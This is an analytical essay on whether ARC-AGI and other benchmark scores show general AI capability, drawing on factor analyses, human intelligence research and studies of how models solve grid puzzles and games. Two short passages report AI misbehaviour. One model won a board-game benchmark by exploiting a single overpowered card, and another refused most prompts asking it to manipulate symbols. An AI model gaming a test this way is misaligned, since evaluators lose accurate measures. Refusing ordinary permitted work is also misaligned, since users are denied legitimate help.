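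Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for size. He took 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, and subtracted from each score what the model's number of parameters predicted. Krakauer, like Zhu, adjusted for date. The correlations shrank in each case but did not disappear:

| Study | Adjusted for | Models | Measure | Before | After |
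|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | size | 4,395 | mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | release date | 19 | share of the first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | 96 | share of the largest factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The 14.9-point fall that Zhu found is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of about five points to a fall of almost 33. The fall was also just short of the 15-point threshold he had set before the analysis. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

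Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and correlated with model size. When he included size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, he found three factors instead, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the results were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the curve without including size, so the curve seems to have broken up the large factor, rather than the allowance for size. His approach also predicted left-out tasks with less error on average than the main alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

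The adjustments suggest that date and size explain a good part of the general factor but leave a substantial part unexplained. Among models of the same age or size, some still tend to do better than others across the tests.

### Predicting a test from the others

If a general factor is to support forecasts, it should at least predict a model's score on a test that had no part in calculating it. Zhu tried this with four economic benchmarks, which approximate paid professional work and the use of software tools over several steps. For each one, the procedure was:

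1. Set that benchmark aside and keep the other eleven.
2. On four-fifths of the models, calculate factors from the eleven and learn how they relate to the missing benchmark.
3. Predict the missing scores of the remaining models.
4. Repeat with different groups of models, until every model has a prediction.

He compared several kinds of information about a model:

| Information used | Variation explained in the missing scores |
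|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Largest of three factors alone | 11% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| All three factors | 81% |

The jump from 46% to 77% is good evidence for the third view. A model's results on other tests predicted its economic scores far better than its age and size did. The largest factor did poorly, however, which shows that calling it "general capability" can mislead. When an analysis divides shared ability among three overlapping factors, the largest no longer measures general capability, and a plain average can do much better.

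Three factors predicted better than the average by a small but statistically reliable margin, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). They did better with the linear methods that fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. With the linear methods, the three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better on average, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

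Zhu also ran a structural test of whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after date adjustment. They don't, by the rule he had fixed in advance. The two tests give different results because they are sensitive to effects of very different sizes. A second dimension counts as a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data would produce, which is hard to achieve in a sample of 96. A slight improvement in prediction is much easier to detect.

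So a single average loses a little information. But Zhu predicted scores on one test from the same models' scores on others, and did not predict how later models would score. The other three economic benchmarks also remained among the eleven, which made the task easier. Zhu notes that removing all four at once would have been a stricter test.

### Where ARC-AGI falls

The three adjusted analyses support a general factor among other tests, but none includes ARC-AGI, so they don't establish how well a gain on ARC-AGI reflects that factor.

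ARC Prize's rankings on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games agree even among models released close together. Of the thirteen entries that solved at least 94% of ARC-AGI-1, eleven date from between 2 September and 17 November 2026. The rankings of those eleven on the two later tests correlate at 0.92, and release date can explain little of that agreement. Differences in harness might explain some of it, and so might model size, since the low scorers include models with "Flash" or "Small" in their names.

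That comparison uses only ARC-AGI tests. The Artificial Analysis index, which includes no ARC-AGI scores, provides a very limited outside check. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index and solved 94.2% of ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the index and solved 72.9% of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini did better on both, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

Two forum analyses compared ARC-AGI with many other benchmarks and reached different conclusions. One, from late August 2026, rebuilt the ECI with four abilities per model and included groups of people as test-takers. Most people do very well on grid puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank everyone correctly on both. In the rebuilt index, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 helped define an ability separate from scientific knowledge, long practical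 tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

The result depended on assumptions, because only about 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same set only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family usually improves on the last.

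The other analysis grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them. It put both sets of ARC-AGI puzzles with research mathematics, long programming tasks and METR's time horizons, and chess puzzles with office work and software repair. The analyst suspected that the ARC-AGI group was mostly recent, hard tests that older models had all failed. If so, these benchmarks were grouped together because of when they appeared, and date adjustment tries to remove this same effect of time.

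Zhu's two tests would settle more than either analysis. Researchers could adjust scores on ARC-AGI-3 and a broad set of other benchmarks for release date and check whether ARC-AGI-3 forms its own factor. They could then leave it out and see how well the other benchmarks predict it. If a plain average of those benchmarks predicted ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly, a new ARC-AGI-3 score would add little to what forecasters already knew. If the other benchmarks didn't predict it at all, ARC-AGI-3 would measure something separate, and a gain on it would be poor evidence of gains elsewhere. ARC-AGI would be most useful to forecasters if other benchmarks only partly predicted its scores, or if its scores changed before theirs did.

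### One ability or many separate purchases

A strong general factor can have two different causes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, describes them as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on them all.

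AI's history includes both narrow and general advances. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on a wide range of language tasks.

In a deep world, a real gain on ARC-AGI-3 should bring gains on work that nobody trained the model to do, whereas in a contingent world it may mean only that developers began paying for skill at games. The general factor in a contingent world would still look strong while developers kept spending on every ability, but it would weaken if they cut back on only some. Forecasters in that world would do better to study companies' budgets and training plans than their models' puzzle scores.

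Ordinary correlations can't distinguish between the two possibilities, even after adjusting for date. A company with more money than its rivals could pay to improve performance on every test in the same month, so its models would lead on all of them even if each ability had needed separate work.

Burnham looked for evidence in the variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. In the data behind an earlier version of the ECI, which covered 39 benchmarks, the first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second component was associated with high scores on computer use and other multi-step tasks, and with low scores on vision and difficult mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

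Anthropic had concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had apparently invested less. That fits the contingent world, but Burnham calls the evidence weak, and the second component was only borderline statistically significant. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have little need for if one ability improved everything. This isn't decisive either, since specialised training may also have broad benefits.

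Progress need not be slow in the contingent world. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train for, and he expects capabilities to keep improving broadly while investment lasts. The reason to expect this there would be that developers keep training for more tasks.

### A test that nobody prepared for

Burnham proposed telling the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether scores still follow the general factor. They should in a deep world, because the underlying ability applies to anything, but only weakly in a contingent world, because no developer has worked on that skill.

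Choosing the benchmark is difficult. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention if leading models fail them. If so, a collection of famous benchmarks would contain too many whose scores the general factor predicts badly.

Epoch AI has since built tests that come close to his description. Its *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions that appear in no other source, each with a single best move, but models' training data includes a great deal about chess. *Mystery Game Puzzles* uses the same design with a game that Epoch keeps secret. Epoch doesn't publish the instructions, example positions or records of the models' answers. This makes preparation much harder, but it also means outsiders can't judge how unusual the game is.

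In a third test, EBR-bench, models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly so that Epoch can see whether they learn from experience. Epoch plots each model's result against the score its ECI predicts, which is almost the comparison Burnham asked for. But all three tests are now inputs to the ECI, so Epoch would have to leave each one out of the index before making that comparison.

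Early results from EBR-bench don't fit a simple picture of general learning ability. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience. Leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert players. By October, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one developer's work on the benchmark, Astra did this by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. Finding the card took some skill, but the perfect scores are weak evidence that Astra had become better at learning from practice.

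## Whether an inference that holds for people holds for machines

People who are good at abstract puzzles tend to be good at much else. This is partly why a puzzle score seems to matter for a machine. A reader who hears that a model has solved 95% of ARC-AGI-2 easily imagines what a person with that score could do. Psychologists have spent a century measuring how well puzzle scores predict other abilities in people. They still disagree about how well a score predicts performance at work, and they have good evidence that a score can rise without a matching rise in general ability.

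### What matrix tests measure in people

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two broad abilities: fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, and crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, such as vocabulary. John Raven's Progressive Matrices, published in 1938, became the standard test of fluid ability. In a simple matrix, the top row might show one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The test-taker has to pick three triangles from the choices below. Harder items combine several rules. For example, the shape may change along the rows while the shading changes down the columns.

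Raven's scores only partly reflect the general factor, although some psychologists treated the test as an almost pure measure of it. In *Raven's Is Not a Pure Measure of General Intelligence* (2015), Gilles Gignac found across three large samples that about half of the variation in Raven's scores was shared with the general factor and another 10% with other tests of fluid ability. About 25% was reliable but specific to Raven's, and the rest was error. A high scorer is therefore probably good at other mental tests too, but somebody could improve at the part specific to Raven's without improving at anything else.

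### From test scores to job performance

Employers have long given ability tests to applicants, so there is plenty of evidence on the tests' predictive validity, measured here as the correlation between test scores and job performance. For two decades the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the estimated share of differences in job performance explained by these tests fell from 26% to about 10% and then 5%.

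The first reduction came from a dispute about a statistical correction. Researchers can usually measure job performance only among people an employer has hired. If the employer used the test to choose them, they all have fairly high scores, and the correlation between scores and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Similarly, height matters in basketball, but it's a poor guide to who is best within a professional team. Researchers therefore estimate how much hiring has narrowed the range of scores and adjust the correlation upward.

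How much hiring narrows the spread of test scores depends on how the employer chose. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread among those hired falls to 60% of the spread among applicants, so the observed correlation should be raised by about two-thirds. If the employer used another method, such as an interview, whose results correlate with the test at 0.5 or less, the spread stays at 90% or more and hardly any correction is needed, unless the employer was extremely selective. The same team's *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) estimates that about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom employers had almost never hired using the test being studied. Earlier reviews had taken a large correction from the other 20% and applied it to all the studies.

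Defenders of the old figure don't accept this. Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued in 2006 that earlier reviews corrected too little, and so understated the correlation by about 25%. Defenders also point out that Hunter had evidence for the large correction he made to the data behind the 0.51, rather than simply assuming it. He found that the spread of scores was about 50% larger across the whole workforce than within each group of employees.

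Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* with a newer set of studies of the same test, covering some 38,000 people, about as many as Hunter's. The difference there was only 6%, after adjusting for the smaller variation among applicants for one job than in the workforce. They also cite Salgado and Moscoso's *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019), which went back to the technical reports behind Hunter's data. Its figure works out at about 30%, or 16% with the same adjustment. These results support a correction well below Hunter's, though not necessarily zero. The revision is still disputed. Kulikowski called it premature in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, and in 2025 he and five other critics published *In defence of cognitive ability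 testing*.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much as the correction. Most of these studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which also reflect teamwork, effort and whether the supervisor likes the person. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report that validity is still near 0.51 when researchers measure performance objectively, for instance by watching people carry out tasks from the job. They also give results for four kinds of reasoning test separately:

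| Reasoning test | Supervisors' ratings | Performance in training | Work simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Verbal | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quantitative | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Logic-based | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Nonverbal tests, the kind closest to Raven's and ARC-AGI, have the lowest figure in every column. The gap is widest for training, where people have to learn something new, which is some evidence against treating abstract puzzles as a good sign of learning ability. The four kinds of test come from different sets of studies, so some of the gap may reflect the jobs involved, and the 0.43 rests on only five studies. Still, even among people, the puzzles that need the least learned knowledge are not obviously the best predictors of how someone will do at work.

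A test's validity also varies between settings. In Sackett and colleagues' revised figures, the average is 0.31, and the middle 80% of settings range from 0.13 to 0.49. Validity seems to have changed over time as well. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep decline. At the extremes, test scores explained 42.3% of the variation in the old data and 2.6% in the recent data. They attribute the fall to rising education. Employers now ask for degrees, so the applicants for any one job are more alike in ability than they used to be. On this account, the correlation fell because the mix of applicants changed, and the tests needn't have got any worse. A benchmark's correlation with useful work could fall in the same way, since the mix of AI models changes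 almost completely every year or two.

### Rising scores and the Flynn effect

All these correlations compare different people at about the same time, but a forecast based on ARC-AGI usually starts from an increase in score. The correlations don't show that raising a score also raises the abilities correlated with it, just as the above-average height of basketball players doesn't show that playing basketball makes people taller.

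The best-known case of rising scores is the Flynn effect, named after the political scientist James Flynn. His *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) reports results from the Dutch army, which had given nearly every young man the same 40 questions from Raven's matrices for decades. The share who got more than 24 questions right rose from 31% in 1952 to 82% by the early 1980s. The gain was about 20 IQ points in 30 years, so an average conscript from 1952 would have scored well below average in 1982.

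Flynn didn't believe that the Dutch had become so much more intelligent. A gain of that size should have multiplied the number of exceptionally gifted people many times over, but he found no sign that anyone in the Netherlands had noticed such an increase. He concluded that the tests measure a kind of abstract problem-solving that has only a weak causal link to intelligence.

Scores have also risen faster on tests of fluid ability, such as matrix tests, than on tests of crystallised ability, such as vocabulary tests. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled data on almost four million people for *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) and found gains of 0.41 points a year in fluid ability and 0.21 in crystallised ability. If matrix tests depended so little on learning and culture, a century of schooling and social change should have affected scores on them less than it affected vocabulary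 scores.

### When equal scores mean equal ability

A comparison between two generations assumes measurement invariance, meaning that people of equal ability can expect equal scores whichever group or period they belong to. In the usual statistical model, a person's score on each part of a test is:

> score = starting level + (loading × ability) + error

The loading is the number of points that one unit of ability adds to the score on a part of the test. Invariance requires each part to have the same starting level and loading in both generations, and the strictest version also requires the same amount of error. A rise in ability should then raise the score on every part in proportion to its loading. Suppose that one unit of ability adds 2, 4 and 6 points on three parts of a test, and that the younger generation scores 2, 4 and 12 points higher. One extra unit of ability accounts for the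 first two gains and half of the third. The remaining 6 points must have some other source, such as a school subject that teaches that kind of question.

Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Flynn effect in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (2004). They used five datasets: Dutch adults, Dutch secondary-school pupils, younger Dutch children, Danish conscripts, and Estonian schoolchildren tested in the 1930s and the 1990s. For each, they fitted the model to the older and newer groups together, required the starting levels and loadings to be equal, and checked whether the model still matched the scores. It didn't match them in any of the five datasets. Scores on some parts of the tests had risen either more or less than a common gain in ability could explain. So the abilities the tests were meant to measure may have produced some of the gains, but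 they can't have produced all of them.

In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests* (2013), Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum reported a similar failure in Raven's, which was not one of the five tests. They looked at which wrong answers people chose, because a wrong answer may still obey one of an item's two rules. Among people with the same total score, those born around 1940 had worked out more of the rules than those born around 1990. Fox and Mitchum think that later generations have learned to look past what the objects in a picture are and ask what role each one plays. That skill is probably useful, but it is much narrower than general intelligence.

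### Practice, coaching and working-memory training

Individuals can raise their scores too, and much faster. *Retesting in Selection* (2007), by John Hausknecht and colleagues, pooled 107 samples with more than 134,000 people and found that taking an ability test again raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points. The gain was larger if people had coaching or saw identical questions.

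Such gains don't appear to be general. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests: No g* (Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues, 2007) combined 64 studies of repeat testing and found that people gained less on the parts of a test that more strongly reflected *g*, the general factor. After statistical corrections the correlation was −1.00, which is suspiciously perfect, and other psychologists have criticised the method because it infers what improved from a pattern across subtests instead of measuring it. But *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (Taylor Hayes and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion by tracking the eye movements of 35 people while they solved Raven's matrices on two occasions. Changes in how they scanned the items accounted for about a third of the variation in their gains. Once the researchers allowed for these changes, the remaining improvement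 was no longer statistically significant.

Working-memory training was more ambitious because it aimed to improve the ability itself without practising the test. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had volunteers watch squares appear in different positions while listening to spoken letters. They had to notice when a position or letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier, and that number rose as they improved. After 8 to 19 days of training, they did better on matrix tests, and those who trained longest gained most.

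Later studies with better controls did not confirm this. Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) gave one group 20 sessions of the same exercise and another group 20 sessions of an unrelated visual search task. Both groups became much better at the task they had practised, but neither improved on any of the tests of reasoning or other abilities. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016), by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, reviewed 145 comparisons. Trained people improved on other working-memory tasks, but there was no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the control group had also trained on something.

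This result is a problem for forecasting from puzzle scores. Working memory and fluid ability correlate strongly across people, but in these experiments raising one did not raise the other. Before the experiments, the correlation had made it reasonable to expect that it would.

### Why the inference may be weaker for machines

A matrix test is useful to employers partly because most applicants have done little to prepare for it. AI developers, by contrast, see an unfinished model's scores, change its training and test it again. Krakauer calls this a feedback loop that psychological testing doesn't have, since the people being tested aren't redesigned in response to their scores. If developers train on similar puzzles, the evidence from coached people suggests that much of the gain may be specific to the test.

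Developers also train their models on much the same text from the web, so two models may do well on the same tests because they learned the same things, even if they share no general ability. Models are far from independent of one another, because companies build each one to improve on the last. The 40,740 employees in the recent review of job performance had tens of thousands of separate upbringings, while a hundred AI models in a table may come from no more than a dozen companies.

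Anyone who takes Raven's Progressive Matrices can almost certainly also hold a conversation, remember what happened yesterday and find the way home. The test only ranks that person among others who can do these things too. A machine's score doesn't imply that it has any of these other abilities. CompressARC, for example, can only solve grid puzzles, and it has no human equivalent.

Even the division between fluid and crystallised ability may not apply to language models. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests for language models into four groups taken from human psychology, one of them fluid reasoning, and expected the scores to fall into the same groups, but they didn't. One of the three tests in the fluid group, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid tests, both mathematical.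 Apart from the general factor, the only grouping that emerged combined knowledge with reading. A test that measures fluid ability in people may therefore measure something else in a model.

Invariance fails in some comparisons of AI scores. Changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by up to 80 points. Whether invariance holds across model generations is an open question. Researchers could repeat the test by Wicherts and colleagues with older and newer models in place of older and younger people, and check whether ARC-AGI scores have risen more than a gain shared with other benchmarks would predict. Epoch's index can't answer this in its current form, because it gives each benchmark a single difficulty and slope for all models and so assumes invariance.

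### The case for carrying the inference over

These objections apply more to a system built for one test than to a commercial model. A company that sells the same model to programmers, lawyers and students has to train it for all of them, and grid puzzles can be only a small part of that training. The nearest human comparison may be schooling, which raises IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) that each extra year adds between one and five IQ points.

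Models' scores on different tests also correlate more strongly than people's do. If a person's score on one test predicts their scores on others reasonably well, a model's score ought to predict its other scores better.

Ilić and Gignac considered whether this difference was real. Tests for people have to be short because people get tired, and shorter tests correlate less with each other. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest of the models' tests, compared with 0.73 among all twelve. For people, the average is 0.55 to 0.60 among only the verbal parts of a standard test, which are closer in range to the models' tests. Ilić and Gignac made these two allowances separately, and each time the models' average was still higher. But making both together compares 0.63 with 0.55 to 0.60, which is a small difference. It is safer to reply only that models' scores agree at least about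 as well as people's.

Agreement between tests also differs from predictive validity. People's scores on different mental tests correlate with each other at 0.45 to 0.50, but with supervisors' ratings at only 0.2 to 0.3. Some of that drop is due to poor ratings, but some is probably because jobs require things that no mental test covers. Models could show a similar drop between benchmarks and actual work, and correlations among benchmarks can't show how large it is.

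In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary asked whether education improves general ability or particular skills. They studied about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests around age 70. Education was associated with higher scores in later life, but the pattern fitted direct improvements in particular skills better than an improvement in the general factor. If broad training affects AI models the way schooling affects people, their rising scores fit Burnham's "contingent" world better than his "deep" one.

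## Whether models solve the tasks by finding the intended rule

Psychologists learned what Raven's scores mean partly by studying how people reach their answers, for instance by tracking their eye movements and analysing their mistakes. Researchers now study AI models in a similar way, because a correct grid doesn't show how the model produced it. People who see gains on ARC-AGI as a sign of wider progress assume that the model worked out the designers' intended rule. Sceptics suspect that it often found a different pattern that gives the same answer.

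### The rules behind correct grids

Much of this research comes from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute. She and two colleagues built the ConceptARC puzzles because, they wrote in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), researchers rarely checked whether AI systems that solved abstract puzzles had grasped the concepts involved. The puzzles look like those in ARC-AGI-1 but are easier. There are 16 groups of ten puzzles, each group about one concept, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

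Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (first released as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*). Each model had to return an output grid and state the rule it had used. The team classified a rule as "intended" if it used the concept the puzzle was about, "unintended" if it fitted all the examples through some other pattern, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples.

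In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the correct output is the colour of the middle one. Claude received the colours as numbers, the usual format for ARC tests. Its rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, and this gave the right grid. In a made-up row of 2, 4, 7, each number appears once, and the second smallest, 4, is also in the middle. If the row were 7, 2, 4, Claude's rule would still give 4, but the right answer would be 2.

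The table shows how often each kind of rule accompanied a correct grid. The models received text and could run Python code, while the people saw images in an earlier online study by the same group.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
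| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 slightly outscored people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 9% of people's. The real gap may be smaller, because the human figure leaves out the 19% of rules that were too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours.

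The published percentages also imply that models were much more accurate when they stated the intended rule. When it did so, o3 got about 96% of the grids right, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended rule. Gemini's figures were almost the same, and Claude's were 77% and 36%. Harder puzzles may explain some of the difference, since they could lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids. But the difference is also what one would expect if rules that fit the examples by accident often fail on the next grid.

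When the models received images, o3's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two scored below 7%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that GPT-4's image version did much worse than its text version. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image tasks, more than it solved. It often misread a grid's dimensions or an object's position. A score can therefore understate, as well as overstate, how often a model finds the rule.

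A model could produce a grid in one way and then state a different rule that fits it, so the team's finding that rule and grid matched in more than 90% of cases does not show that the models used the rules they stated. The stated rules also varied between runs. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only a little over half of the grids. The percentages are therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solved any particular puzzle.

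### Other uses of the same rule

A newer study from the group doesn't rely on what models say about their methods. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that anyone who has understood a rule can do more with it than complete one grid. They gave five later models the examples from each puzzle and asked them to do five things:

- write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid
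- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that contains a mistake
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

They used 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 50 new ones that they wrote themselves:

| Model | Public: one grid | Public: all five tests | New: one grid | New: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
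| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

These drops exaggerate the problem, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. The team also retested 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Running all five tests once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and running a single test five times did so in 20.2%, so repetition alone would have revealed most of the failures. Without the invention test, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

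Beger and colleagues also report that models frequently contradict rules that they have correctly written as programs. When the program was correct and the model's answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. A more useful measure is how often models failed another test after writing a correct program. For the public puzzles, the paper's counts imply that they misjudged 7% of the pairs, failed to invent a valid pair 16% of the time, and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, the rates were about 19%, 40% and 30%, though from far fewer cases. Each test began in a fresh session, so some of these errors may show only that the model failed to find the rule a second time.

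The low scores on the new puzzles can't be compared with human scores. The team kept a puzzle if at least one member other than its author could solve it, but did not measure how people would do on all five tests. It also ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money.

A simpler check is to test one rule on many grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software to generate 1,600 puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids overall. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had had a 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, either a partial rule or trouble applying the right one.

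Even consistent success doesn't require general ability. The team trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten grids on 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples per puzzle and on 58% when it had 24, a higher share than any of the large models reached with three.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They measured how often two puzzles that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activity than two that used different operations. This peaked at 73%, where chance would be 50%, and was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model had therefore formed some abstractions that apply across puzzles. The team did not show that the model uses these abstractions to produce its answers, which would require altering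 the activity and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

### Changing the symbols or the rule

Beger and colleagues ran a perturbation test, which changes how the puzzles look but not their rules. They replaced the ten digits in the public ARC-AGI puzzles with other symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and an @ sign for 3. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

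The team concluded that GPT-5.2 had become too dependent on the standard digits. That is plausible, but the team did not report checking whether the model could read the new symbols as easily as the digits. Even if familiarity with the digits explains the whole drop, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and two-thirds on ARC-AGI-2. The experiment was preliminary and covered one model, which was released before scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90%.

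Some newer models lose little accuracy when the text of math problems is altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to competition problems, such as scrambling the letters. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52%, because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so a fall in score can have causes unrelated to reasoning. The results also don't establish whether the same models would do well on altered grid puzzles.

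Changing the rule would test whether a model is following the examples or recalling a familiar type of puzzle. In the frame-filling puzzle, for instance, a tester could redraw the examples so that the stray cell's colour fills the space outside the frame. A model that recalls similar puzzles might still fill the inside. Beger and colleagues left such changes to future work.

### What replays of the games revealed

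The games produce a longer record than the puzzles because a model can make hundreds of moves and comment on them as it plays. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the hidden games. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It describes three common kinds of failure.

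In the most common failure, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In a painting game, Opus found by its fourth step that one key rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never concluded that it should aim the bucket and then pour to copy the target picture.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. ARC Prize says such mistakes led models to waste moves on controls that didn't work as predicted.

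Finally, models sometimes won a level without learning how the game worked, much as an unintended rule can happen to produce the right grid. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways despite their similar scores. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea and then dropped it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

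ARC Prize chose these examples and doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so its comments come from a separate run in a mode that asks for fuller explanations. Both models also played with the minimal harness, and its limited memory may be part of why Opus never connected what it had learned at steps four and six. Records of play can't show whether a failure came from poor reasoning or poor memory. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier analysis of ARC-AGI-3 records. That analysis didn't compare different ways of writing down and testing a theory, so it couldn't show that doing so would solve the models' problems.

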